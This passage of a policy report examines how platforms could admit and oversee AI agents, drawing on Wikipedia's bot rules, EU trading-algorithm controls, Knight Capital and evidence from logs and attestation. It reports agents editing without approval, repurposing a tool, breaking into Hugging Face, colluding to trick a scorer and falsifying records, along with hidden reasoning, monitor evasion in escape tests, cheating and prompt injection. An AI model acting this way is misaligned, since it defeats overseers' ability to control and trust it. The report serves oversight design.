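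Deployers whose bots are refused can appeal on a public noticeboard, where editors can also challenge a bot that already has approval. A challenge may lead to a new condition on the bot instead of a full withdrawal of approval. The approvals group has no authority over deployers, so complaints about a person's conduct go elsewhere. Wikipedia therefore treats faulty programs separately from dishonest deployers, a distinction that Apple's broad fraud clause blurs.

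Approval also lapses, after a week's notice, if the bot and its deployer have both been inactive for two years. The deployer then has to apply again. Any platform could easily adopt this rule to remove dormant registrations that attackers might otherwise take over.

### The agent that didn't apply

In the first week of March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began writing and editing articles, mostly about AI safety and forecasting. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes it as an agent built with Anthropic's Claude and OpenClaw. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) names Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of Covexent, as its deployer.

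Volunteers flagged one of the agent's articles as AI-generated on 6 March. When they asked, it said that it was an AI agent and admitted that it had no bot approval. Ilyas Lebleu, an administrator who edits as Chaotic Enby, then blocked it, according to ForkLog. IBTimes UK reports that the agent said it had not applied for approval because it relied on a "plausible interpretation" of the rules. Malwarebytes reports that it also said it disliked the slow approval process. A language model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of why it acted as it did.

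Wikipedia's rules justified the block because they let any administrator block an unapproved bot. Even the agent called it "fair". Nobody had to prove the articles were bad, and The Wikipedian calls one of them a competent summary. Headbomb, a member of the approvals group, compares approval to a driving licence, because people who drive without one can get into trouble however well they drive.

An application would probably have failed anyway, because the policy generally bars unsupervised bots from making changes that depend on context, such as correcting spelling. Writing whole articles depends on context far more. The policy allows exceptions, such as reverting vandalism when the community has accepted a certain rate of false alarms.

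Gizmodo quotes the agent's complaint that it had been "editing for weeks" before anyone objected, a claim that doesn't fit the dates above. The agent said that Jacobs had told it to edit Wikipedia, but that it chose the articles itself and nobody approved its changes.

The blocked agent could still write on its own talk page, as blocked users usually can. When Lebleu asked about its purpose, it answered at length and named its supposed deployer. It later accused editors of incivility and harassment, and lost access to that page too. Under the bot policy, deployers should not answer messages about a bot from the bot's account. That rule seems wise here, because an agent can invent an answer or expose somebody's identity, and its promises don't bind anyone.

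One editor had silenced the agent by posting a string of characters designed to trigger Claude's safety features. A second attempt failed, and an editor then found evidence in the agent's public code that its deployer had changed the software in between. This method works only until the deployer disables it. The block was more dependable because it applied to the account, whatever software was behind it.

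On 19 March editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which ignored warnings and used residential proxies (connections that make traffic appear to come from people's homes). Administrators blocked that account too. Neither agent was hard to catch, but these two cases don't show how many others went unnoticed.

### Rules on AI-written text

Later that month editors adopted a guideline proposed by Lebleu against using text generated by language models in new or existing articles. Adair (2026) explains in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that the previous guideline covered only new articles written from scratch. Editors may still use a model to suggest refinements to their own writing, provided they review the suggestions and the model adds no content. IBTimes UK reports that the vote was 40 to 2 and that the rules also allow translation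 with human oversight.

In June Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales said AI should be kept from editing directly because, although newer models fabricate less, the problem remains "very, very bad" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*). By late August editors had also extended the rules for fast deletion to "unambiguously LLM-generated pages" (Czarking0, Mitchsavl and Barkeep49, 2026, *Again and Again*).

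These rules apply to text, whether a person pastes it in or an agent posts it. The bot policy still determines whether an agent may edit at all. Its definition of a bot depends on whether a person decides on each change, so even an agent working at a human pace needs approval. Some editors worried that the policy wouldn't catch such agents, and they are difficult to recognise.

Under the ban, a deployer who wants an agent to write articles has almost no chance of approval, and so has a reason to hide the agent. Amazon's refusals have the same drawback. But Wikipedia's ban is easier to defend, because many editors see human authorship as part of what the encyclopedia offers, and readers can still use AI elsewhere.

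### OpenAI's agents on Wikimedia sites

In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, said it had found activity by agents it believed OpenAI was running. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes the foundation's finding that almost all the edits were tests in sandboxes, practice areas that general readers don't see. A few changed the settings of a citation tool, apparently so that the agents could use it to fetch data from other sites. Nobody had sought approval for any of this. Greig's *Wikimedia Foundation* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't respond to questions.

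English Wikipedia's policy allows bots to make a few infrequent test edits in the sandbox without approval, so some of the sandbox edits might not have needed it. That exception doesn't cover trying to turn a citation tool into a relay, and a trial of an ordinary editing task wouldn't reveal that kind of behaviour.

The agents also made millions of automated requests and may have contributed to a partial outage of a data service in May. Wikipedia's approval procedure does little to prevent this, because it covers bots that make changes, not those that only read pages. The policy does forbid bots from downloading large parts of the encyclopedia page by page, but enforcing the rule requires somebody to notice and trace the traffic. Muncaster (2026), in *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms*, quotes the foundation's concern about the "difficulty and effort" of doing so. Platforms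 therefore need to limit traffic as well as require approval for actions.

### What other platforms could copy

Even a good trial leaves some risk. If an agent completes 300 actions without a fault, its true fault rate could still be about 1%, so its next 10,000 actions might include 100 bad ones. Undoing 100 bad Wikipedia edits at a minute each would take less than two hours, but 100 mistaken bookings of non-refundable hotel rooms at $150 each would cost $15,000.

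Fewer people can check those actions, too. Any reader can inspect a bot's edits, but only the shop, the customer and perhaps the deployer can see an order. The shop may not recognise a mistake, such as an order for the wrong shoes, because only the customer knows what the agent was supposed to buy.

Wikipedia's rules for administrator bots suggest a partial solution. Where practical, such a bot can run "dry" during its trial, without the powers it would need to carry out its decisions. A shop could similarly let a new agent fill baskets but leave the customer to place each order, and record how often customers change the contents. This would make trial mistakes cheap and bring in the one person who can recognise them. (Some customers will approve a basket without looking, so the results would be a little flattering.)

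The trial should also include vague or badly written instructions. Muncaster quotes Bri Frost of the company Cloud Range, who recommends giving agents such instructions and checking whether they stay within their permissions. An ordinary bot with one fixed task needs this test less.

Volunteers couldn't do all this for thousands of agents, but a large company might. Suppose 5,000 agents each need a 50-action trial, and a reviewer spends a minute on each action. That is about 4,200 hours of work, or roughly two full-time jobs for a year. Now suppose each agent needs a separate trial for each of ten kinds of task, four times a year because its model changes. The work then grows to about 83 full-time jobs, which Amazon could afford but a small forum could not.

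Platforms can reduce the work by requiring trials only for tasks that could cause serious harm. A shop might let any identified agent search its catalogue, within a traffic limit, but require separate trials for placing orders and requesting refunds. An agent that failed only the refund trial could still search and place orders.

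## Stock exchanges: testing and stopping trading algorithms

Wikipedia's volunteers can take their time over a trial because bad edits are easy to undo. Stock exchanges also admit other companies' software, but a trading algorithm can send thousands of orders a second, and a mistaken trade loses somebody money immediately. Regulators therefore require automatic limits on what an algorithm can do, as well as tests before it goes live. The limits are probably more useful than the tests. In 2012 a faulty program at the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The tests EU exchanges now require would probably have missed the fault, but a cap on the firm's total position could have stopped the program within a minute.

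A trading algorithm is a program that decides at least part of an order to buy or sell, such as its timing, price or quantity. EU law calls exchanges and similar markets trading venues. A venue's members are the firms that may send it orders. An order waits in the venue's order book until the venue matches it with an order on the other side or the sender cancels it. Disorderly trading is, roughly, trading in which prices jump or systems overload for reasons unrelated to what the shares are worth. One member's faulty algorithm can cause disorderly trading for everyone in the market.

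### What a venue must ask for

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) sets the EU's rules for venues. A venue must check whether each prospective member meets conditions on order controls, the qualifications of key staff and testing. It must reassess members every year, taking into account how much damage each one's trading could do, and keep a record of those that fail.

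Before deploying or substantially updating an algorithm, a member must run conformance tests on it in an environment that the venue keeps separate from the live market. These tests check basic functions, such as whether the algorithm can submit and cancel an order, process market data and recover from a lost connection.

The member must also certify that it has tested the algorithm to avoid disorderly trading, and explain how it did so. The venue has to offer a simulator or dummy securities, but members can test elsewhere. The venue doesn't have to check whether the tests were adequate or what they showed. The certificate still has some value because a member that lies can lose its membership, which is much harder to replace than an agent's account.

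The 2017 regulation was still in force in September 2026, but its rules may soon change. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA final report on SI notification, the volume cap and transparency calculations* (2025) describes a draft replacement that ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, sent to the Commission in April 2025. The draft adds requirements for circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when prices move too far.

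### Limits, records and the kill function

Venues must limit how many orders each member can send per second. They must also reject any order that is unusually large or whose price falls outside a set range (a "price collar").

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms to run similar checks themselves. Before deploying an algorithm, a firm must set limits on the number and value of its orders, the positions it can build up and the number of venues it can use. The firm must also have a throttle that counts how often a strategy has repeated itself. After a set number of repeats, the system switches off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

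With records like those trading firms must keep, platforms and deployers could answer many of the questions that arise when an agent is suspended. A firm must record every material change to its trading software, including who made it, who approved it and when. It must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader or client responsible for each order. High-frequency traders must record each order immediately and keep the record for five years. Firms must also reconcile their trading logs with the venue's data, which makes gaps and alterations easier to spot. Platforms and deployers could compare their records of an agent in the same way, before any dispute begins.

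The EU's kill function cancels only unmatched orders, although the term usually means a control that stops an automated system at once. It doesn't reverse completed trades or prevent an algorithm that is still connected from sending new orders. To stop new orders, the venue has to suspend access for the whole member or for a single trader. It must be able to do so on its own initiative or at the request of the regulator or the member itself. Requesting its own suspension is useful to a firm that has lost control of its software, and the deployer of a hijacked agent may need the same option.

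Each firm must also assess its algorithms and controls once a year and write a validation report, which senior management must approve. In the United States, the market access rule (Rule 15c3-5) requires brokers to have controls that prevent erroneous orders and orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits. A broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule. Knight's chief executive had signed such a certificate less than five months before the firm's controls failed.

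### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, described what went wrong at Knight in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders. To prepare for a New York Stock Exchange programme that started on 1 August, Knight wrote new SMARS code meant to replace Power Peg, an old function it had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once it had filled a parent order, and had not retested Power Peg afterwards.

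Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight didn't require a second person to check, and nobody noticed.

When the market opened on 1 August, the other seven servers worked correctly, but on the eighth the flag activated Power Peg, which no longer stopped when a customer's order had been filled. From 212 customer orders, SMARS sent millions of child orders and made over 4 million trades, for more than 397 million shares. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading, so other investors traded at different prices than they otherwise would have.

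Knight had a chance to prevent this. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw the positions growing, but they had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Technicians tried to repair the system while it was still trading, and in the process removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which made those servers run Power Peg too.

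The SEC fined Knight $12 million, less than 3% of what the firm had already lost. This was the first enforcement action under the market access rule (SEC, 2013).

### Which demands would have caught the fault

The EU regulations came later, so applying them to Knight is hypothetical. The table gives a judgement on each requirement, based on the SEC's account.

| Demand | Would it have stopped Knight? | Reason |
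|---|---|---|
| Conformance test | Probably not | The new code worked wherever Knight had installed it |
| Certificate of testing | Probably not | Knight could have honestly certified the new code |
| Size limit on each order | Probably not | Each child order could be small |
| Price collar | Probably not | Knight had a price limit, but it didn't apply to these orders |
| Limit on orders per second | Perhaps | A firm as busy as Knight would need a high limit |
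| Second person reviews each change | Probably | The reviewer could have noticed the missed server |
| Throttle on repeated executions | Probably | Power Peg kept repeating the same step |
| Firm-wide cap that blocks new orders | Yes | The unwanted positions ran to billions of dollars |
| Kill function | Only partly | The server would have kept sending new orders |

The market access rule already required the firm-wide cap. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The final positions reached $6.65 billion, over 3,000 times the limit. If they grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million within the first second. At that rate, a $100 million cap would have stopped the orders after about 41 seconds, and Knight would have lost about $7 million if the loss grew in proportion to the positions.

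Knight also had no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. In its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), ESMA now expects firms to check the running total of child orders against the parent order, so that a loop can't order more than the customer asked for. The same check would suit AI agents well, because it would catch an agent that had ordered four jackets for a customer who asked for one, whatever the cause. The deployer is usually better placed than the shop to run the check, because the deployer knows what the customer asked for.

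The annual certificate, by contrast, had no effect. Because of a drafting error that the chief executive didn't notice, it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule. Better wording wouldn't have helped much, since the chief executive sincerely believed that the controls complied, and an honest attestation is only as reliable as the review behind it. Knight's initial review had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.

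### Coming back after a failure

EU venues must publish their policies on suspending access. But the venue regulation sets no conditions for lifting a suspension, so each venue decides what a member must show to regain access.

The exchange rules of Eurex (2026), a German derivatives exchange, give its management board the power to admit and suspend firms. A separate surveillance office collects all the trading data and can demand documents from members, carry out inspections and enter members' premises. If a suspended firm said it had fixed a faulty algorithm, the exchange could presumably use these powers to check. Amazon has no comparable right to inspect Meta's servers. Like any other shop, it would have to obtain that right by contract or rely on someone else's inspection.

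Eurex also has smaller restrictions that end automatically. When a firm has too many orders in the book, the trading system rejects new ones until the number falls back to the limit. The firm doesn't have to appeal, because the condition for regaining access is clear and the system can measure it. A shop could similarly stop an agent from placing new orders until its user has confirmed or cancelled the pending ones.

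For serious failures, the SEC's settlement with Knight is a more useful model, although it didn't suspend the firm. Knight had to hire and pay an independent consultant, whom SEC staff could reject. The consultant had to review how Knight developed and deployed software, its capital limits and its response to incidents, and recommend changes. Knight could propose alternatives, but had to accept the consultant's recommendations if they couldn't agree. The consultant then had to certify that Knight had made the changes, and review the new controls again within 180 days. Knight couldn't dismiss the consultant without the SEC's approval, and the consultant couldn't take other work from Knight during the engagement or for two years afterwards.

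This is far stronger evidence than the box that Google's suspended users ticked. It is also slow and expensive, so it would make sense for a company whose agent serves millions of people, but not for someone running OpenClaw at home.

The review should also cover more than the system that failed. In October 2011 Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in the live market. It fixed that system without checking whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. A platform that readmits an agent should likewise check whether the fault could recur in another form. For example, if text planted in a product review made an agent buy gift cards, blocking gift card purchases wouldn't stop other planted text from making it change the delivery address.

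### Algorithms that learn

Neither of the main EU texts on algorithmic trading by firms specifically mentions AI. ESMA's non-binding briefing of February 2026 explains how regulators should apply both texts to AI.

ESMA says a firm should consider testing again after changes such as retraining a machine-learning component or replacing an outside provider. The second would plausibly cover a deployer that switches to another company's model. The briefing warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. A platform that requires new tests only after large updates would miss such a change, so it should also require them at fixed intervals.

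A firm that uses someone else's algorithm remains fully responsible for it, and must be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent. If an algorithm chose the price or quantity, having a person approve each order doesn't exempt the firm. For purchases, this rule seems better than Wikipedia's, which exempts edits that a person decides on, because people can approve things carelessly.

ESMA also says that algorithms should be explainable and that firms should be able to explain how AI affects their decisions. This is harder to satisfy because, as the law firm CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* points out, many AI tools may not be explainable. Limits on orders don't have this problem, because a price collar works the same way whether a simple formula or a neural network chose the price. ESMA says some firms already use AI, including generative AI, to produce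 signals that a conventional algorithm then turns into orders, often with no human intervention. It tells firms to consider the risks of such signals when they set their limits.

Having limits doesn't guarantee that they work. Regulators reviewed firms' controls after a sudden crash in Nordic markets in 2022. They found that most firms had controls but implemented them in different ways, and not always robustly.

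### What doesn't carry over to agents

Exchanges deal with a limited number of professional firms, which have compliance staff and enough money to pay for at least some of their mistakes. A shop or social network might face millions of deployers, so it couldn't check each one's staff and controls every year.

Smaller traders can use an exchange through one of its members. The member can give clients direct electronic access, which lets them send orders under the member's trading code. It remains responsible for those orders, applies its own limits, which clients can't change, and gives each client a unique code. If a client passes the access on to others, the member must be able to tell their orders apart, but doesn't need to know who they are. This is close to what Cloudflare's hashed identifiers do for agents. A hosting company could sponsor hobbyists' agents as a member sponsors its clients,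 though it would probably charge for the risk and turn away people it considered unsafe.

Trading algorithms also do little more than submit, change and cancel orders, and a venue can measure most of the danger as a price, a quantity or a rate. Limits on spending and on the number of orders would work fairly well for shopping agents too. But an agent on a social network can stay well within every limit and still do serious harm with one message, such as a convincing request for a friend's bank details.

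Finally, the required tests check whether an algorithm might cause disorder, not whether it is meant to manipulate the market. A manipulator's algorithm can submit and cancel orders flawlessly, and may need to, since one common trick is to place orders that mislead other traders about demand and then cancel them. Detecting this requires monitoring the algorithm's live trading. EU firms must monitor their own and their clients' trading for signs of manipulation, and A&O Shearman's *Delegated regulations on disclosures and trading under MAR published in OJ* reports that the EU updated its list of those signs in 2026 to account for algorithmic trading. Platforms would need a similar list for agents, and it would be harder to write. Cancelling a large order seconds after placing it is a recognisable pattern, but if an agent steers its user towards a worse product for a commission, the shop's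 records may show only an ordinary purchase.

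## Logs, attestations and tests as evidence of safe behaviour

An exchange can compare a trading firm's records with its own because the law requires both to keep them. The deployer of a shopping agent usually has no such duty, so a platform has to decide what evidence to ask for. It can ask for a log of what the agent did, an attestation from a chip or an auditor, or test results. A log is most useful in a dispute because it covers the behaviour in question. A test is more useful before admission, but its result may not hold for a different task or a newer version. A deployer could honestly supply all three and still see its agent misbehave the next day, so even with good evidence, a platform has reason to limit and monitor the agents it admits.

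### What a useful log contains

A log should record what the agent did, on whose instruction and with what permission. If a user asks an AI travel agent for a refundable hotel room and it books one that isn't refundable, a useful log would contain the user's request, the booking and the permission the agent had to make it.

| Field | Example | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and running copy | Company A's travel agent, copy 5512 | Deployer, and the platform if the agent identifies itself |
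| Versions | Agent 3.1, model of 4 November, calendar tool 2.0 | Deployer |
| User's instruction | "Book a refundable room in Leeds for Friday" | Deployer |
| Permissions | May book rooms up to $200 | Both |
| What the agent read | The hotel's page as it appeared at 10:02 | Deployer, and the platform for its own pages |
| Action | Booked a non-refundable room for $150 | Both |
| Time | 10:02:40 UTC | Both |
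| Result | Booking confirmed and card charged | Both |

Each field helps separate one explanation from another. If the page clearly said "non-refundable", the agent probably made a mistake. If the page contained hidden text telling agents to ignore refund terms, someone hijacked the agent. If the deployer had changed the model the night before, the update is the first thing to check. Without a record of the user's instruction, nobody could tell that anything had gone wrong, because the agent had permission to make the booking.

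The software around the model should write the log, and the agent should not be able to edit it. A summary that the agent writes afterwards is weaker evidence, because it is the agent's own account and may be wrong or incomplete.

### How chained hashes reveal a deletion

A tamper-evident log is built so that people can detect later changes. Each entry usually includes a hash of the entry before it, which is a value computed from that entry's text that changes completely if anyone alters the text. If someone changes an entry, it will no longer match the hash stored in the next one.

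| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02:11, searched for refundable rooms | none | 4f1a |
| 2 | 10:02:40, booked a non-refundable room | 4f1a | b77e |
| 3 | 10:03:05, told the user the room was booked | b77e | 09c3 |

Suppose the deployer deletes entry 2. Entry 3 still contains entry 2's hash, b77e, but the entry now before it has the hash 4f1a, so anyone who checks the chain finds the gap. The deployer could repair the chain by writing 4f1a into entry 3, but that would change entry 3's own hash from 09c3, and the deployer would have to recalculate every later entry too.

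A deployer can do all that in moments on its own computer, so the chain is good evidence only if somebody else already holds a later hash. If the deployer had sent 09c3 to the hotel site that evening, the repaired log would not match it. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) points to the existing public logs for website certificates as a possible model for keeping such records. Sending a hash takes almost no effort and doesn't disclose what the agent did.

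But a chain can't reveal that an action was never recorded, or that an entry was false when the software wrote it. If the agent's software had left out the booking from the start, the log would contain only the search and the message, and every check would still succeed. To catch either problem, someone has to compare the log with a separate record. If the hotel site has 41 bookings from the agent and the deployer's log has 40, the difference is worth investigating.

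### What the logs showed after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, shows how much good records can establish and how much they can leave open. For the investigation, two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days working at OpenAI.

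Their two main sources were a copy of an unauthorised message board and about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and each transcript contained one agent's actions and written reasoning.

These records showed fairly clearly what the agents did. Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart used the board to help each other cheat on their tasks, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The researchers could often identify which agent wrote a message and which agents read it.

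The researchers could also judge the agents' motives from their reasoning. The agents seemed to want mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, and seemed less interested in stealing the answers. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026), one of the three researchers, writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Hugging Face could hardly have learned these motives from its own logs, but a platform would want to know them because an agent that breaks in to learn how it is being scored might treat the platform's own checks the same way.

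At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained false records in which an agent appeared to run one command while something else ran. All the cases METR found were small, obvious experiments. It saw no sign of larger falsification but couldn't rule out subtler cases. A hash chain wouldn't have helped, because the entries were already false when they were recorded.

Other records were incomplete. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the researchers estimated them and checked the method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity. To estimate how much was missing, the researchers drew 100 random messages from the board, looked for the matching actions in the transcripts, and concluded that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. A platform and a deployer could run the same check on a sample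 of orders in an afternoon.

The researchers also couldn't read everything, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They relied heavily on AI agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. These assistants made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. METR saw no sign that they lied, but isn't confident that it would have noticed.

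Violations can be hard to find in an agent's logs. 杨 (2026), in *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准*, describes a Meta benchmark of 169 logs from AI research agents that cheated, though researchers had inserted the cheating in 128 of them. A log contained 264 commands on average, and typically only one was the cheat. The best model scored 64.88 out of 100 on a measure that rewards finding the cheating commands and penalises false alarms, and most of the others scored below 53. If a platform's suspension notice gives the time of the violation, the deployer can read a few entries instead of searching the whole log.

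### What the investigation left out

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, and OpenAI set the dates. The investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. A platform deciding whether to readmit a deployer would care most about whether the fixes work, so it would need separate evidence of that, however good the account of the original incident was.

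OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR says that, apart from cases it points out, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models, but it admits that it weighed the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. That concern reasonably calls for tact, but it is also a reason not to treat such an investigation as fully independent.

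A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, on the forum LessWrong, called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive and asked for the kind of access that American air-crash investigators have. OpenAI also had outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validate key findings of its own report. Their validation is useful evidence, but the company under investigation chose them.

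METR wants AI companies to log incidents like the Hugging Face one systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. This seems right for large developers, but it would be excessive for minor errors, such as a booking agent reserving the wrong room.

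### Why written reasoning has become weaker evidence

The judgment about motive in the Hugging Face case depended on the agents' written reasoning. In March 2026 OpenAI still described such reasoning as generally easy to monitor but warned that this might change, and by December it had started to. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

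凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. For models tested earlier, the limit was about six minutes. If a model can do that much reasoning without writing it down, a log of its reasoning may omit the part that matters. Recent models are also better at leaving out a topic when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests gave explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models do this in ordinary use.

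Most platforms see an agent's actions but never its reasoning. AISI tested monitoring under the same limit by asking models to escape from simulated restricted environments while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest environment, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of all runs, so about 16% of runs ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and a shop's customers would presumably use a better protected one. Still, a platform shouldn't assume that watching actions will work as well on future agents as it did on earlier ones.

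AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) notes that developers typically use one advanced AI agent to monitor another by reviewing its actions and reasoning. This is still worthwhile, but clean-looking reasoning that a deployer offers as proof of innocence is weaker evidence than it would have been a year ago. Reasoning that contains a plan to break a rule is still strong evidence against an agent.

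Asking an agent how it behaved is no substitute for checking. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, that all five cheated, and that most wouldn't admit it afterwards.

### What a chip can attest

Remote attestation lets one computer show another which software it is running. Typically, a protected part of the processor calculates a hash of the software as it loads. The platform then sends a random number, and the processor uses a secret key tied to its manufacturer to sign both the hash and the number. The platform checks the signature and looks up the hash in a list of approved versions. It also confirms that the number is the one it just sent, which stops a deployer from reusing an earlier response.

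A valid attestation is strong evidence that the approved code ran on that machine, but not that the code is safe. An agent that obeys prompt injections produces the same valid attestation before and after somebody hijacks it, because the attack arrives in the text the agent reads and leaves the program unchanged.

The attestation may also cover less of the agent than it seems to. If the model runs on another company's servers, a chip in the deployer's computer can attest only to the program that calls the model, but most of the decisions come from the model. Covering both would also require an attestation from the model's owner.

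Attestation can catch real faults, within limits. At Knight Capital, one of eight servers was running old code. A routine comparison of hashes would have shown the difference before the market opened, but not that the old code was dangerous.

Salfeld-Nebgen suggests a narrower use that seems more practical, in which an agent runs one approved calculation, such as a dosage, and submits proof that the registered, audited code produced the answer. A travel platform could ask for the same proof for refund calculations, which would make them predictable even though the agent itself would remain unpredictable.

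### Audit certificates and identity

An auditor can examine an agent and sign a certificate, which a platform can check in the same way as a signed request. A genuine certificate can still rest on a poor audit, as Knight's annual certificate showed. A useful certificate would at least name the version, the tests, the date and an expiry date. For example, a retailer could use a certificate stating that "version 3.1 stayed within its spending limit in 500 test purchases in November", but would learn almost nothing from one stating that "Company A's agent is safe".

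Deployers will usually choose and pay their auditors, who then have a reason to be lenient. The SEC dealt with this in the Knight case by reserving the right to reject the consultant Knight chose. Platforms could similarly agree on which auditors to accept.

A certificate also has to stay attached to the right agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, by Chan and colleagues, proposes agent IDs that would help with this. It also proposes ways to tie an agent to a legally responsible person or company, report incidents, and reverse an agent's actions. Reversing actions would help platforms more than another certificate, because a platform needs much less evidence before admitting an agent whose mistakes can be undone.

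Standards for identifying software are developing quickly. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group called WIMSE on identity for programs that call each other across systems. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, list it alongside OAuth 2.1 and Microsoft's Entra Agent ID. They argue that such systems can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. They are right about this gap, though they are also promoting their own design to fill it, a registry that links each agent to a legal person.

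### Evidence at the moment of action

Under Salfeld-Nebgen's main proposal, "institutional attestation", an agent plans freely but can't carry out a designated risky action itself. A separate system, called the hub, permits the action only after independent sources have confirmed each precondition. This avoids having to judge whether the agent itself is safe. Similarly, a doctor may prescribe a controlled drug only if other parties confirm certain facts, such as a valid licence and a check for drug interactions.

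In the paper's example, an agent finishes a new feature and tells the hub that it intends to release the feature to a company's live software. The hub replies with a unique identifier, int-7f3a, and a list of the confirmations the agent needs. The agent collects them from three sources, each of which signs its answer together with the identifier and an expiry time. In this version, the test result comes from the paper and the other two are invented.

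| Source | What the policy requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | All pass, covering at least 80% of the code | Passed, 94.2% covered |
| Code review | At least two approvals, no unresolved comments | Two approvals, no comments |
| Security scan | No critical or high-severity vulnerabilities | One high-severity vulnerability |

The hub checks the three signatures, the identifier and the expiry times, and confirms that no answer is missing. It then applies the policy and refuses because of the vulnerability. The agent can repair the code and collect new confirmations. It can't forge a clean scan because it lacks the scanner's key, and it can't reuse last week's scan because that has a different identifier. The hub records the decision and the signed answers in a tamper-evident log, so an outsider can repeat the check later.

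The same arrangement could work for refunds on a retail site. The carrier would confirm that the parcel had arrived, the payment company would confirm that the refund was going to the original card, and the customer would confirm the request. A hijacked agent couldn't send the money to a stranger's card without a false confirmation from one of them.

The weaknesses come mostly from the limits of the sources' information. A signature shows only that the carrier reported the parcel as delivered, so a customer who mailed a box with a brick in it would pass the check. A fact can also change between the check and the action, a risk that short expiry times reduce but don't remove. The hub's checks also don't establish whether the user wanted the action, and an agent could pursue a harmful goal through a series of steps that each meet the rules.

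Someone also has to write the right policy. Knight's faulty release might well have passed all three checks in the table, because the policy doesn't require the new code to have reached every server. A fourth condition could require matching hashes from all the servers, but the need for it is easier to see in hindsight.

Salfeld-Nebgen has published a working prototype but no measurements from real use, and accepts that the delay and engineering work may be too much for routine actions. For example, if the confirmations cost 30 cents per action and prevented one bad action per 2,000 actions, they would pay for themselves only when a bad action costs more than $600. They would then be worth using for a large bank transfer but not for a small household purchase.

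### Gray Swan's cheating tests

Most public data on the safety of AI models comes from the companies that make them, as InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) points out. Gray Swan, a security start-up, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to provide independent results. One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks.

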